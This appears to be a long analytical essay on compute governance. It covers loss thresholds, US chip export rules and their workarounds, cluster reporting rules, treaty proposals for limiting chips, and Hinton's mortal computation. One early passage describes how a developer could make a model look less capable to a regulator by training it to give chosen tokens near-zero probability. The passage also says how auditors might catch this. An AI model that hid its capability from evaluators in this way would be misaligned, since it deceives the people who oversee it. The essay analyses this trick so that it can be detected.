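Companies can't yet compare their losses directly because their tokenisers divide text differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 104. One company's tokeniser cuts the passage into 130 tokens and the other's into 160, so the first company reports a loss of 0.80 per token and the second 0.65. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignored this difference would seem much closer for Anthropic. OpenAI employees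 replied, correctly, that this is easy to adjust for. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters in the passage gives both models in the example the same result.

The test text is a larger obstacle, because each company tests on its own code. A model might predict its own developer's programming style more easily than other styles, and some code is more repetitive. For these reasons, Kaplan says that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily prepare a shared test set. The third party would have to keep the text secret, because a model trained on it would get an artificially low loss.

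Under a limit, however, a company would want its loss to look high. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text that contained one, because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. A developer could also raise the loss more subtly by training its model to give one token in every thousand a probability of 10^−30. Each such token would have a loss of 69, which would raise the average by 0.069. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would then appear to have a loss of 0.76, and it would remain almost as useful if the chosen tokens were unimportant.

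Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data, or train the model a little further to see whether the hidden skill returns. Disputes would be harder to settle when a company had changed its training honestly. For example, it might switch to predicting several tokens at once for good technical reasons, and get a worse score on ordinary next-token prediction as a result.

Nobody knows how low loss can go, either, as Pachocki concedes. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the minimum is above zero, and a drop of the same size removes a larger share of the avoidable loss near that minimum. If the minimum on OpenAI's test were 0.60, going from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable loss, while going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half.

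### Loss against a count of operations

| | Training FLOP | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | Yes, from the training plan | Only as a forecast | Only as a forecast |
| Checkable by outsiders | Roughly, from the hardware or the model's design | Only with access to the pretrained model | Yes for released models |
| Comparable across companies | Yes, with common counting rules | Only with a shared text and an adjustment for tokenisers | Yes, with the same tests, budgets and harnesses |
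| Close to ability | Loosely; omits better methods | Closer for pretraining; omits later training and inference | Closest, for the skills that the benchmarks test |

Timing is less of a disadvantage for loss than it first seems, because a developer can forecast loss from smaller runs with a scaling law and then track it during training. Loss falls gradually, so the developer could stop a run that was approaching the limit. A regulator would have more trouble forecasting loss because it would need to know how good the developer's methods were, and loss is more informative than compute because it reflects improvements in those methods.

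The more serious weakness is that outsiders would struggle to check a closed model's loss. They can estimate its FLOP count, though only to within a factor of three. They could measure loss exactly, but only with the probabilities from the model right after pretraining. Companies with closed models sell access to a later version, whose probabilities reinforcement learning has changed, and they usually reveal few or none of these probabilities. Ivanov could make his comparison because he used open weights.

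A lower loss also does not guarantee more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a mathematical study from January 2026, proves that the more accurate of two models does not always have the lower perplexity. For example, on ten questions with two possible answers each, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 60% every time gets all ten right, with a loss of 0.51. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 99% on nine questions and 10% on the last gets only nine right, but its loss is 0.24.

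Loss would be more useful to a regulator as a supplement to the operation count than as a replacement. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's loss curve plotted against training FLOP instead of dates. That graph would show how much of the fall in loss since February 2026 came from larger training runs and how much from better methods, and therefore how quickly a compute threshold needs to change.

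## US export rules: describing a chip by its rated speed

US export rules describe a chip by its rated speed, regardless of what anyone runs on it, whereas operation counts and pretraining loss describe a model. This suits exporters, who can read a chip's speed from its specifications but may never learn which models the buyer trains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of sensitive technology, issues the rules. They are based on the assumption that a chip's rated speed is a good guide to the models a buyer could build with it.

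### Total processing performance

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second (in trillions) × bit length

The factor of 2 is there because each step is a multiplication and an addition. Chipmakers normally count both in their advertised speeds, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 15,824. At 8 bits it performs about 1,979 trillion, which gives 15,832.

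The two results agree because most AI chips double their speed when the numbers are half as long. If BIS had set its limit in plain operations per second, the H100 would have counted as twice as powerful at 8 bits as at 16. If it had limited only 16-bit speed, a maker could have disabled 16-bit arithmetic and sold a very fast 8-bit chip. DeepSeek-V3 shows that 8 bits are enough for most of the computation in training.

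BIS uses whichever precision gives the highest TPP. It counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, which avoids the doubt about integers in the EU's definition. It ignores the higher speeds that chipmakers advertise for matrices with many zeros.

Halving the number of bits sometimes more than doubles a chip's speed. Nvidia's newer B300 performs roughly 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits. Its TPP is therefore about 60,000, nearly four times the H100's, but a developer who trains in 8 bits gets only about two and a half times the H100's speed.

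### The 2022 limit and the H800

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first version of the rule in October 2022. A chip needed a licence for China if its speed multiplied by bit length was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second, the figure in ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Nvidia's leading chip at the time of drafting, the A100, was just over the first limit, at 4,992, and exactly at the second.

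The limit on links makes sense for training, since slow links leave fast circuits idle until data arrives. But a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the rule by designing a chip that failed just one. The H800 kept the H100's arithmetic speed, more than three times the first limit, but had slower links that fell below the second.

DeepSeek later worked around those links with software, but BIS had already dropped the link test in October 2023, explaining that it had learned of chips outside the rule that were nearly as good for training as those inside it. (In one reply to public comments, BIS said it was keeping the test, but the new entry for advanced chips contains none.) The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so it now needed a licence too.

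### The 2023 limits and performance density

Once links no longer counted, a buyer might have replaced a few large chips with many small ones, each below the limit. BIS therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP / area of the chip in square millimetres

Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. The 2023 rule combined the two measures in two tiers:

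| Tier | TPP | Performance density | Treatment of data-centre chips for China in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Exporter notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Exporter notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |

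A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 2,400 can avoid both tiers only if its density is below 3.2, so it must be larger than about 750 square millimetres, which is close to the largest single chip that current equipment can print. Such a chip uses nearly as much silicon as an H100 but has about a seventh of the speed. The density test does not apply below a TPP of 1,600, so a buyer could match an H100's rated speed with ten chips rated at 1,590, but would have to pay for all ten and connect them.

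The rule also depends on a chip's intended use. A gaming chip with a TPP of 4,000 falls outside both tiers if its maker did not design or market it for data centres. A chip with the same circuits would need a licence or a notification if it were sold for data centres.

### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China under the 2023 rule. Its TPP is about 2,370 and its density about 2.9, each slightly below the relevant limit. BIS no longer restricted link speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 the full link speed it had removed from the H800. The rule also didn't limit memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads data from its main memory.

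| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | TPP | Density | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,370 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, which is roughly its relative speed in training. During training, the chip loads a weight from memory and uses it on thousands of tokens at once, so arithmetic takes most of the time. If DeepSeek had pretrained V3 on the same number of H20s at the same utilisation, pretraining would have taken about a year instead of 54 days.

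Generating text is different, because a model writes one token at a time and each token depends on the last. For every new token, the chip has to read all the active weights from memory again, and does only 2 FLOP with each. Take a model with 30 billion parameters stored in 16 bits, or 60 gigabytes, which fits on either chip:

| Time for one step of writing | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | 17.9 ms | 15.0 ms |
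| Arithmetic for 1 request | 0.06 ms | 0.4 ms |
| Arithmetic for 128 requests together | 7.8 ms | 51.9 ms |

A chip can read from memory and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long the work takes. With one request, the H20 and the H100 both spend nearly all their time reading. The H20 writes up to 67 tokens per second and the H100 up to 56, although the H100 has almost seven times the rated speed.

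The H20 loses this advantage on a busy server, which handles many requests together and reads the weights once for all of them. With 128 requests, arithmetic speed limits the H20 to about 2,500 tokens per second in total, against 7,200 for the H100. Reading a user's prompt is also heavy on arithmetic, because the model can process all the prompt's tokens at once.

Long texts favour the H20 again. To generate each token, the chip must also read the stored keys and values for the earlier tokens in that request. Requests cannot share these, so reading them takes longer as the texts grow, however many requests the server combines. Reasoning models generate very long texts, both for users and during reinforcement learning. A chip that is slow at pretraining can therefore still contribute to a model's ability, both in later training and when people use it.

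TPP does not measure any of this. In April 2025 the US government went outside the published formula and told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or other chips with similar memory bandwidth or link speed. A few months later, it agreed to grant such licences.

### Newer chips in December 2026

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added memory bandwidth to the licensing policy in January 2026. BIS now reviews applications to export a chip from the United States to China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The AMD chip only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's Blackwell chips exceed both limits, and BIS presumes that it will refuse applications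 to export them.

The H200 is as fast as the H100 and has more memory bandwidth, so this policy opens the way to chips that BIS would have presumed to refuse under the 2023 rule. It attaches conditions to them:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports of it to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number shipped to US customers.
- The exporter must show that the sale will not delay US orders or divert manufacturing capacity from US users.
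- An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users.

The exporter must also report the chip's link speed, memory capacity and peak power consumption. With these figures, a regulator can judge a chip's usefulness for inference much better than with TPP alone. But the bandwidth limit affects only how BIS reviews an application. Memory is not part of the 2023 test for whether a chip needs a licence.

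The buyer's nationality matters as well as the chip's destination. According to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), BIS confirmed in May that the licence requirement covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they are. The January policy is stricter for these subsidiaries than for buyers in China. BIS may review a Chinese company's application case by case if the H200s are going from the United States to Shanghai, but by default it refuses a licence for the same chips if they are going to the company's data centre in Malaysia.

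### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could avoid these rules by renting chips located outside China. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In 2023 BIS cited reports of Chinese companies using data centres abroad and asked cloud providers to comment on possible rules. It adopted one three years later, which its press release (2026) describes as bringing remote access closer into line with physical shipments.

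The rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. Linked data centres that work as a single system count together. Data centres that already supply more than this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

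Twelve million TPP is the rated speed of about 758 H100s. On that many chips, V3's pretraining would take about five months, and a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 13 months at 40% utilisation. Under the rule, a company willing to wait could therefore train a fairly large model without a licence, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years.

Because the limit adds up speeds instead of counting chips, it does not loosen with each new generation and may even tighten. Two hundred B300s, each with a TPP of 60,000, reach the limit, but for 8-bit training they match only about 500 H100s.

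A Chinese company could weaken the limit by splitting its work across sites, for example by renting 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres. This would suit inference, since separate sites can answer separate requests, but it would make pretraining very awkward. The limit may also not cover chips outside the controlled classes, such as the H20, which falls outside them under the 2023 formula but is well suited to serving a model.

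Morrison Foerster also describes two wider changes. BIS added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass chips on, with an exception for qualifying US-owned customers. It also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it had already declined to enforce. That rule would have controlled the weights of some closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It was BIS's only attempt to regulate the export of trained models directly, and BIS now relies on controlling the hardware.

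### Evidence that the limits bind

China's largest AI sites are much smaller than America's. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, used satellite images to count and measure the rooftop cooling units at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. From these, they estimated that the computers in four buildings could draw 286 megawatts. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer that the three buildings in operation hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

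A 910C has 0.76 times the rated speed of an H100, so the Horinger site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as many. Cottier and Bye think only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

National totals also differ greatly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026. If a 910B is worth a third of an H100, these chips total less than 0.9 million H100-equivalents, fewer than at Colossus 2 alone. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and names export controls as the main constraint on Huawei's growth.

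Much of this evidence concerns controls on chipmaking equipment rather than the TPP limits. Huawei makes too few chips largely because the United States and its allies restrict that equipment. The TPP limits worsen the shortage by preventing Chinese buyers from filling the gap with Nvidia's best chips, but they also send those buyers to Huawei. BIS acknowledged in 2023 that its rules might create an opportunity for Chinese suppliers.

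### Evidence from Chinese models

Chinese models appear to be closer to the frontier than we would expect from computing power alone. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) places China "at the frontier of the global model race", citing open-weight models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a personal newsletter, puts the recent US lead at three to six months. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, as estimated, a developer with a twenty-fifth of its rival's compute would need about three years to catch up with the rival's present models.

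Better software explains part of the difference. DeepSeek's methods let it train a strong model on the H800, and the engineers who trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro further on Ascend chips raised utilisation from about 12% to 34%, which is like nearly tripling the number of chips. A chip's TPP includes neither gain. But American companies can use better methods too, especially those that DeepSeek publishes, and a method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves the ratio between the two countries unchanged. Software can close the gap only where Chinese developers find improvements that their competitors do not use.

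Chinese companies also had more American computing power than the export rules would lead one to expect. Parekh attributes their progress to smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented abroad and training on the output of American models. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign chips at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. That is 12 times the capacity of Horinger and probably more than the combined capacity of all the Ascend 910s Huawei had sold by March. A good Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that software can replace chips, unless its developer discloses where it trained the model and whose output it used.

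A national total is also a poor measure of what one training run needs. If Huawei devoted all of Horinger to a single run for 90 days, it could perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP at 34% utilisation, or 7 × 10^25 at 12%. Even the lower figure is about 20 times the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. China's shortage of chips therefore need not prevent a company from training a much larger model than V3. The shortage does more to limit how many large experiments Chinese companies can run at once, how many customers they can serve and how much reasoning their models can do for each customer.

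For this reason, I think the chip limits are more likely to restrict the scale of Chinese AI than to block any particular model.

The remote-access rule will test this view during 2027. Before the rule, ServerNews projected that rented capacity would reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year. If BIS enforces the rule and Chinese companies still release models only a few months behind US ones, better methods and domestic chips will have replaced much of the capacity they rented. Parekh instead expects the US lead to grow to nine months.

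## Limits on the number of chips: US reporting rules and treaty proposals

Export rules mostly rate chips one at a time. Other rules and proposals set a limit for a whole cluster. The reasoning is that if a government knows who owns the large clusters, it also knows who could train a powerful model. How well this works depends on how well the number of chips predicts what their owner can do with them.

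### The cluster rule in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 required anyone who acquired, developed or owned a large cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. According to the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, a cluster was large if it met three conditions:

- Its machines stood in a single data centre.
- The network connecting them carried more than 100 gigabits per second.
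- Its theoretical maximum speed for training AI was 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second.

At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for reporting a model. The cluster rule therefore applied to owners who could train a reportable model in about a month, whether or not they planned to.

The order did not specify a numerical precision, as Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out. The number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends heavily on this and on other choices about what to count:

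| Chip and method of counting | Speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | Chips needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16 bits, multiply-and-add counted as one operation | 495 | 202,000 |
| H100, 16 bits | 989 | 101,000 |
| H100, 8 bits | 1,979 | 50,500 |
| H100, 8 bits, at the rating for matrices with many zeros | 3,958 | 25,300 |
| B300, 8 bits | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| B300, 4 bits | 15,000 | 6,700 |

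The owner of 70,000 H100s would have had to report them if the order counted 8-bit operations, but not if it counted 16-bit operations. The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests the chip's fastest format, while "for training AI" suggests a format that developers train in, which in 2023 was usually 16-bit. A year later, DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications in 8 bits. If the order meant a format that developers train in, the threshold therefore fell from 101,000 H100s to 50,500 without any change to the order.

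In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal counted a multiply-and-add as two operations and excluded the higher ratings for matrices with many zeros, but it still did not specify a precision. It raised the network condition to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. For comparison, each network card in DeepSeek's H800 cluster carried 400 gigabits per second.

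Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter of any new cluster or training run above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer questions about security, ownership of the weights and safety tests. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the reports would take them 5,000 hours a year in total.

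BIS had already collected this kind of information once, through a mandatory survey in January 2024, but the quarterly system never took effect. AGORA, a database of AI policy, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says the order showed that governments can run such a reporting system, but notes that it relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical check.

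### A treaty that starts at 16 chips

A far lower limit appears in a draft treaty from MIRI, the research institute that advocates compute limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI that could destroy humanity. The draft's main limits are:

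| Above this limit | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | The cluster must be in a declared facility, open to inspection |
| 10^22 FLOP in a training run | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which may use only listed techniques |
| 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |
| 10^24 FLOP in a training run | Banned |

Governments would have 120 days to find and register their clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would be just within the limit, and a third in the same building would put the owner over it. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so few individuals would own enough to be affected.

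The ban on training starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and less than a third of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the 2025 frontier because better methods will make models trained with that much compute more capable over time. By their count, 50 to 100 models exceeded the limit in mid-2025, many of them with public weights. Governments can't recall those weights, so the draft limits further training.

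### How the chip limit supports the training limits

The chip limit is meant to make a banned training run impractically slow for anyone outside the register. At 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform:

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s

The cluster does about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. It reaches 10^22 in 18 days, 10^23 in six months and 10^24 in five years. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which makes the chips two and a half times as fast, so the cluster reaches 10^22 in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years.

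A training time of two to five years is a serious obstacle to training a new model from scratch. The chip limit supports the ban on further training much less, since 16 H100s could reach 10^23 FLOP in ten weeks to six months.

The draft restricts the use of existing models even less. At 8 bits per weight, DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes, about half the memory of 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 H100s could therefore run the model, but would take 19 years to pretrain it at the speed per chip that DeepSeek measured. The draft allows this because it treats today's models as safe enough to keep using. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also written at MIRI, warns that if someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even the small clusters able to run it.

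### Other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them give numerical thresholds: the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre), and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). The H100 counts below are based on 16-bit speed.

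| Proposal | Training run needs approval or a licence above | Training run banned above | Cluster regulated above | Cluster banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | No limit |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) |
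| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No limit | 10^25 FLOP | No limit | No limit |

The bans on training differ by a factor of 1,000, which partly reflects disagreement about how close current models are to being dangerous. At 40% utilisation, the largest unregulated cluster would need about eight years to reach the size of training run that requires a licence under *A Narrow Path*, nine and a half months under Aguirre's proposal, and 18 days under the MIRI draft. When this takes longer, inspectors have more time to find a cluster whose owner is training without permission, but the rules also cover more small clusters than the training limit alone would require.

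### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

A limit on the number of chips means little unless the rule names the chip. A draft US export rule from early 2026, since withdrawn, set its first tier at 1,000 Nvidia GB300s, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. A limit stated in H100-equivalents can cover every make of chip, but it counts each chip only by its rated speed.

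**Precision.** The MIRI draft adds up total processing performance, the export-control measure that multiplies speed by bit length. By this measure a B300 counts as 3.8 H100s, although in 8-bit training it does the work of only 2.5. Four B300s therefore stay just below the limit. At 40% utilisation, the largest unregistered clusters compare as follows:

| Cluster | FLOP in a year | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^24 |
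|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, 16 bits | 2.0 × 10^23 | 18 days | 5.0 years |
| 16 H100s, 8 bits | 4.0 × 10^23 | 9 days | 2.5 years |
| 4 B300s, 8 bits | 2.5 × 10^23 | 14 days | 4.0 years |
| 4 B300s, 4 bits | 7.6 × 10^23 | 5 days | 1.3 years |

The draft's training limits count either the operations performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A 4-bit operation therefore counts in full towards the ban on training, although the chip limit gives it a quarter of the weight of a 16-bit one. If developers learn to train well in 4 bits, the same 16 H100-equivalents will reach the threshold for the ban much sooner.

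A limit on computing speed alone would permit 106 of Nvidia's H20s, although each can generate text for a single user faster than an H100. Scher and colleagues partly correct for this by also limiting total memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. This permits only 13 H20s, which have 96 gigabytes each. It permits nine H200s, which match the H100's computing speed but have 141 gigabytes each. The memory limit doesn't account for how quickly a chip can read its memory.

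The MIRI draft uses network speed only to decide which machines belong to the same cluster. Machines count together if they are in one place or connected by links above 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than an ordinary internet connection. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s therefore count as 2,048 H100s, even though their links are less than half as fast.

**Software.** By rated speed, 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips equal 760 H100s. At the utilisation engineers achieved with DeepSeek-V4-Pro before they tuned the software, the 1,000 chips would do the work of about 220 H100s running at 40% utilisation. After tuning, they would do the work of about 650.

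Al Ramiah and colleagues advise against including all of these factors in a rule. They prefer operations or operations per second as the main trigger, because the other measures are complex and vary too much from system to system. They accept that memory and links determine how much of its rated speed a cluster can use, and suggest them for secondary checks.

### Rated speed and work done

Al Ramiah and colleagues' advice makes sense for deciding who has to register. Owners can look up the rated speed before they switch anything on, and can't lower it by claiming their software is poor. A limit based on achieved speed would also let a cluster go unregistered until its engineers improved the code, as the team using Ascend chips did.

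The rated speed of a supervised cluster is a poor guide to how much computation it has done. A monitored facility with 1,000 H100s running at full 16-bit speed for 30 days could perform 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the amount that the MIRI draft would ban in one run. At 40% utilisation it would perform 1.0 × 10^24, and at 10%, which is plausible for a service that answers users' requests, 2.6 × 10^23. An inspector who knew only the rated speed could not rule out a banned run, but a reliable record of 2.6 × 10^23 operations would rule out any such run within that month. If the operator had declared ordinary inference and the record showed 40% utilisation, the inspector would have good reason to ask what else the chips were doing.

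Regulators should therefore track work done as well as rated speed. The MIRI draft would do something close to this by requiring operators to declare their workloads and allowing inspectors to rerun some of them to check. Ansari notes that H100s already have counters for operations, but thinks that meters secure enough for a treaty still need research and development.

A total of operations does not distinguish one large training run from thousands of small jobs, so inspectors would still need the declarations. The parties would also have to agree on which operations to count. The MIRI draft refers to operations "done", which seems to include repeat calculations of results that a chip has discarded. The European Commission excludes these repeats, so the draft's count could be up to a third higher for the same model.

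### The case for counting chips

The main argument for limiting chips is that they are physical objects, few companies can make them, and governments can trace them whatever software they run. A developer can change its training method quickly, but it can't obtain and run 10,000 accelerators without a manufacturer, a seller, a building and a lot of electricity.

The supply chain for advanced chips is unusually narrow. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used to print them, and Koopmanschap and Barten list three producers of the fast memory these chips need. China's supply chain is the main exception, although its output is still small.

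Existing chips are also fairly easy to trace to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They estimate that outsiders can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 megawatts), but that smaller sites are much harder to identify.

This evidence supports a limit like the 2023 order's better than a limit of 16 chips. A cluster at the order's threshold would be five to ten times the size that outsiders can reliably find, while a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents would be about 1/600 of that size. Governments would have to find the small clusters through sales records, compulsory declarations and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

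### Why a fixed limit loosens

The strongest objection to limiting the number of chips is that the same number can train more capable models each year. Expressing the limit in H100-equivalents corrects for faster chips but not for better training methods. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, and Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60.

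At the threefold rate, a limit that starts at 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two, 0.6 after three and 0.2 after four to keep the same models out of reach. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. A limit of 0.2 would therefore equal the capacity of roughly one or two home computers. At the sixtyfold rate, the limit would fall to that level in about a year. Barnett also warns that advances in training one model across many sites could weaken limits on individual clusters.

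Regularly revising the limits can delay the problem. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower the training threshold whenever a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Each reduction would cover more owners of smaller clusters, which are the hardest for inspectors to locate.

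The MIRI draft would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but consider them necessary, because AI could still improve through better algorithms if only computing power were limited. They hope to keep the restrictions narrow, and in 2025 they estimated that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. AI systems now do a growing share of it, and Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI could automate the work.

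## Hardware that cannot be separated from what it has learned

The rules described so far were written for chips that run whatever program their owner loads. Some engineers are working on hardware that doesn't fit this description. In one kind of design, the learned values work only on the device that learned them. In another, anyone can copy the model to other machines, but the chip can run only that model.

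### Hinton's mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed the first kind of design in a 2022 paper, *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*. Makers of digital chips spend heavily to make every copy of a chip give the same results. Hinton suggested dropping that requirement and using cheap, slightly irregular analog circuits, which represent numbers by continuous quantities such as voltages. Each device would then learn settings that suit its own circuits. If one connection passes 20% more current than intended, the device learns a lower setting for it, and nobody has to measure the fault. The same settings would give wrong answers on a device with different faults, so Hinton concludes, in a passage that Kleiner quotes, that the computation "is mortal: it dies with the hardware".

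In return, the device should use much less energy. A digital circuit needs about n² single-bit steps to multiply two n-bit numbers, or 64 steps at 8 bits, while an analog component can multiply in one physical event. Moving data takes even more energy. In *Neuromorphic Engineering*, a review of chips modelled on nervous systems, Mead (2022) estimates that ordinary digital designs use more than 1,000 times as much energy as necessary, mostly because they carry data along wires to the circuits that need it. Sending a signal off the chip takes at least another 1,000 times as much.

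### Learning without a backward pass

Backpropagation, the method behind the usual backward pass, requires an accurate description of every step in the forward pass, including how each step's output responds to a small change in its input. Nobody has that description for a device whose quirks haven't been measured. A developer could instead nudge one weight at a time and see whether the error falls, but a model with a billion weights would need a billion trials for each round of adjustments. Nudging all the weights randomly at once is quicker, but the effect of any one weight is then obscured by the effects of the others.

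Hinton's forward-forward algorithm replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. The network sees real examples, such as a picture of a 7 labelled "7", and false ones, such as the same picture labelled "4". Each layer has its own goal, which is to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones. Hinton measures the response by its "goodness", the sum of the squares of the layer's outputs:

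probability that the example is real = 1 / (1 + e^−(goodness − threshold))

With a threshold of 3, outputs of 1, 2 and 0.5 have a goodness of 5.25, which gives a 90% probability that the example is real. Outputs of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 have a goodness of 1.5, which gives a probability of 18%. The layer adjusts its weights to raise goodness for real examples and lower it for false ones. It then rescales its outputs to a standard overall strength, so the next layer has to learn from their pattern. Training a layer requires only its own inputs and outputs, so an unmeasured component elsewhere in the device does not interfere.

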